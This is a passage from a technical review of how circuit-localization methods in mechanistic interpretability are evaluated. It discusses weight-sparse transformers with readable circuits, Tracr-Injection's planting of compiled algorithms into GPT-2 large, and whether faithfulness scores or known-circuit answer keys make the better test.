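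In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the circuits small enough to read. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that did each one well enough. At the same level of task performance, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

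One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early MLP block marks the opening quotation mark and records its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a longer list should dilute the average and make the model miscount. Gao and colleagues found that this happens in both the circuit and the full model, and that longer lists also make ordinary models of similar ability miscount.

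The researchers found these circuits by pruning rather than specifying them in advance. They confirmed them by replacing the rest of the model with averages, and then by ablating the circuit itself. Scoring other methods against these circuits would therefore partly measure agreement with one learned mask and one kind of ablation. People can also read the weights and correctly predict new mistakes, which is stronger evidence than ablation scores alone. That evidence is slow to gather. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

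*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, may make this easier. It tests explanations of single weights and finds that they work for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. An answer key built from explained weights would depend less on the choice of ablation.

These models learn from real code and do many tasks at once, which makes them more natural than InterpBench's. But their sparsity is artificial, and it removes much of the difficulty of localization by discouraging a model from spreading one concept over many components. Gao and colleagues also say that such models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have started to train sparse models together with an existing ordinary model, using learned maps that translate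 activations between the two. If the translation were accurate, we could learn something about the ordinary model from a circuit in the sparse one, but the results so far are preliminary.

#### Planting an algorithm in a pretrained model

The most direct answer to the realism problem would be to put a known circuit into a model that already has ordinary abilities. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried this with GPT-2 large and three algorithms: checking whether several types of bracket balance, counting the letter "x", and adding two numbers. They compiled each program with Tracr and then trained GPT-2 on three objectives:

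1. Give the right answers on the task.
2. Hold the program's variables in the residual stream after each layer, in a form that a linear map can read out.
3. Keep making the same predictions as before on ordinary web text.

They also mixed the rest of the residual stream between examples during training, so that the model had to rely on the planted variables. The model learned the tasks with 95% to 99.9% accuracy, and its predictions on unrelated text barely got worse. Adding noise to the planted variables hurt accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model uses them.

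It is less clear that the model runs the planted program. The bracket model scored 97% to 99% on harder and longer problems, compared with 75% to 89% for a model trained without the second objective. But the counting model was right only 2.8% of the time on sequences three times as long, and 4.6% of the time when "z" replaced "y" as the other letter, which shouldn't matter for counting "x". Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that the model may not represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data.

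This method specifies which variables the residual stream should contain after each layer. It doesn't determine which heads and MLP blocks compute them or which edges carry them, so it provides no known answer for scoring a localization method that returns edges. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest using planted algorithms to benchmark such methods but don't do so themselves.

Strict training has the opposite strength, since it assigns each step to particular components and penalizes any influence from the others. Combining the two would mean training GPT-2 to do a new task through chosen heads while keeping its other abilities intact. A localization method would then have to find a known circuit among many heads and MLP blocks used for other tasks. But researchers would still have imposed that circuit, and it would probably lack the backups and partial overlaps that pretraining seems to produce.

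### The case for relying on one kind of test

The best argument for relying mainly on faithfulness is that it measures an effect in the model we want to understand. If a circuit restores the behaviour of GPT-2 or Llama on new prompts, that result holds regardless of what we find in a small model built as a testbed. To apply testbed evidence to the real model, we first have to argue that the two models are alike. For someone who wants to predict or change what the real model does, a circuit that works may be enough even if others would work too.

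This argument is strong when the circuit will be used in a way that resembles the test. It is much weaker for claims about mechanism, because a method can train directly on the score, and the score does not show when the method has found a different route to the same output. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, edge-level SP kept the output steady but ranked the edges less accurately, which could be detected only because the correct edges were already known.

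One argument for relying mainly on known circuits is that researchers can identify mistakes, count them and look for their causes only when they know the correct circuit. Biologists learn from simple organisms in a similar way. If nobody has seen a method find a correct circuit, there is little reason to believe it has found one in Llama.

Biologists can check whether a finding in flies also holds in people, but researchers can't check whether a method that finds the right circuit in a built model also does so in a real language model, where the right circuit is unknown. Tests on built models also miss mistakes caused by features those models lack. For example, a good AUROC on a model without backup heads doesn't show how the method would handle them. Even for built models, the answer keys are uncertain, because strict training doesn't settle which edges the model uses.

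Known circuits are therefore most useful for developing a method or a measure, because researchers can use them to trace an error to its cause. For choosing between finished methods on a particular pretrained model, faithfulness on that model is more relevant, provided that the circuits are small and the methods' scores differ by much more than the usual error in those scores.
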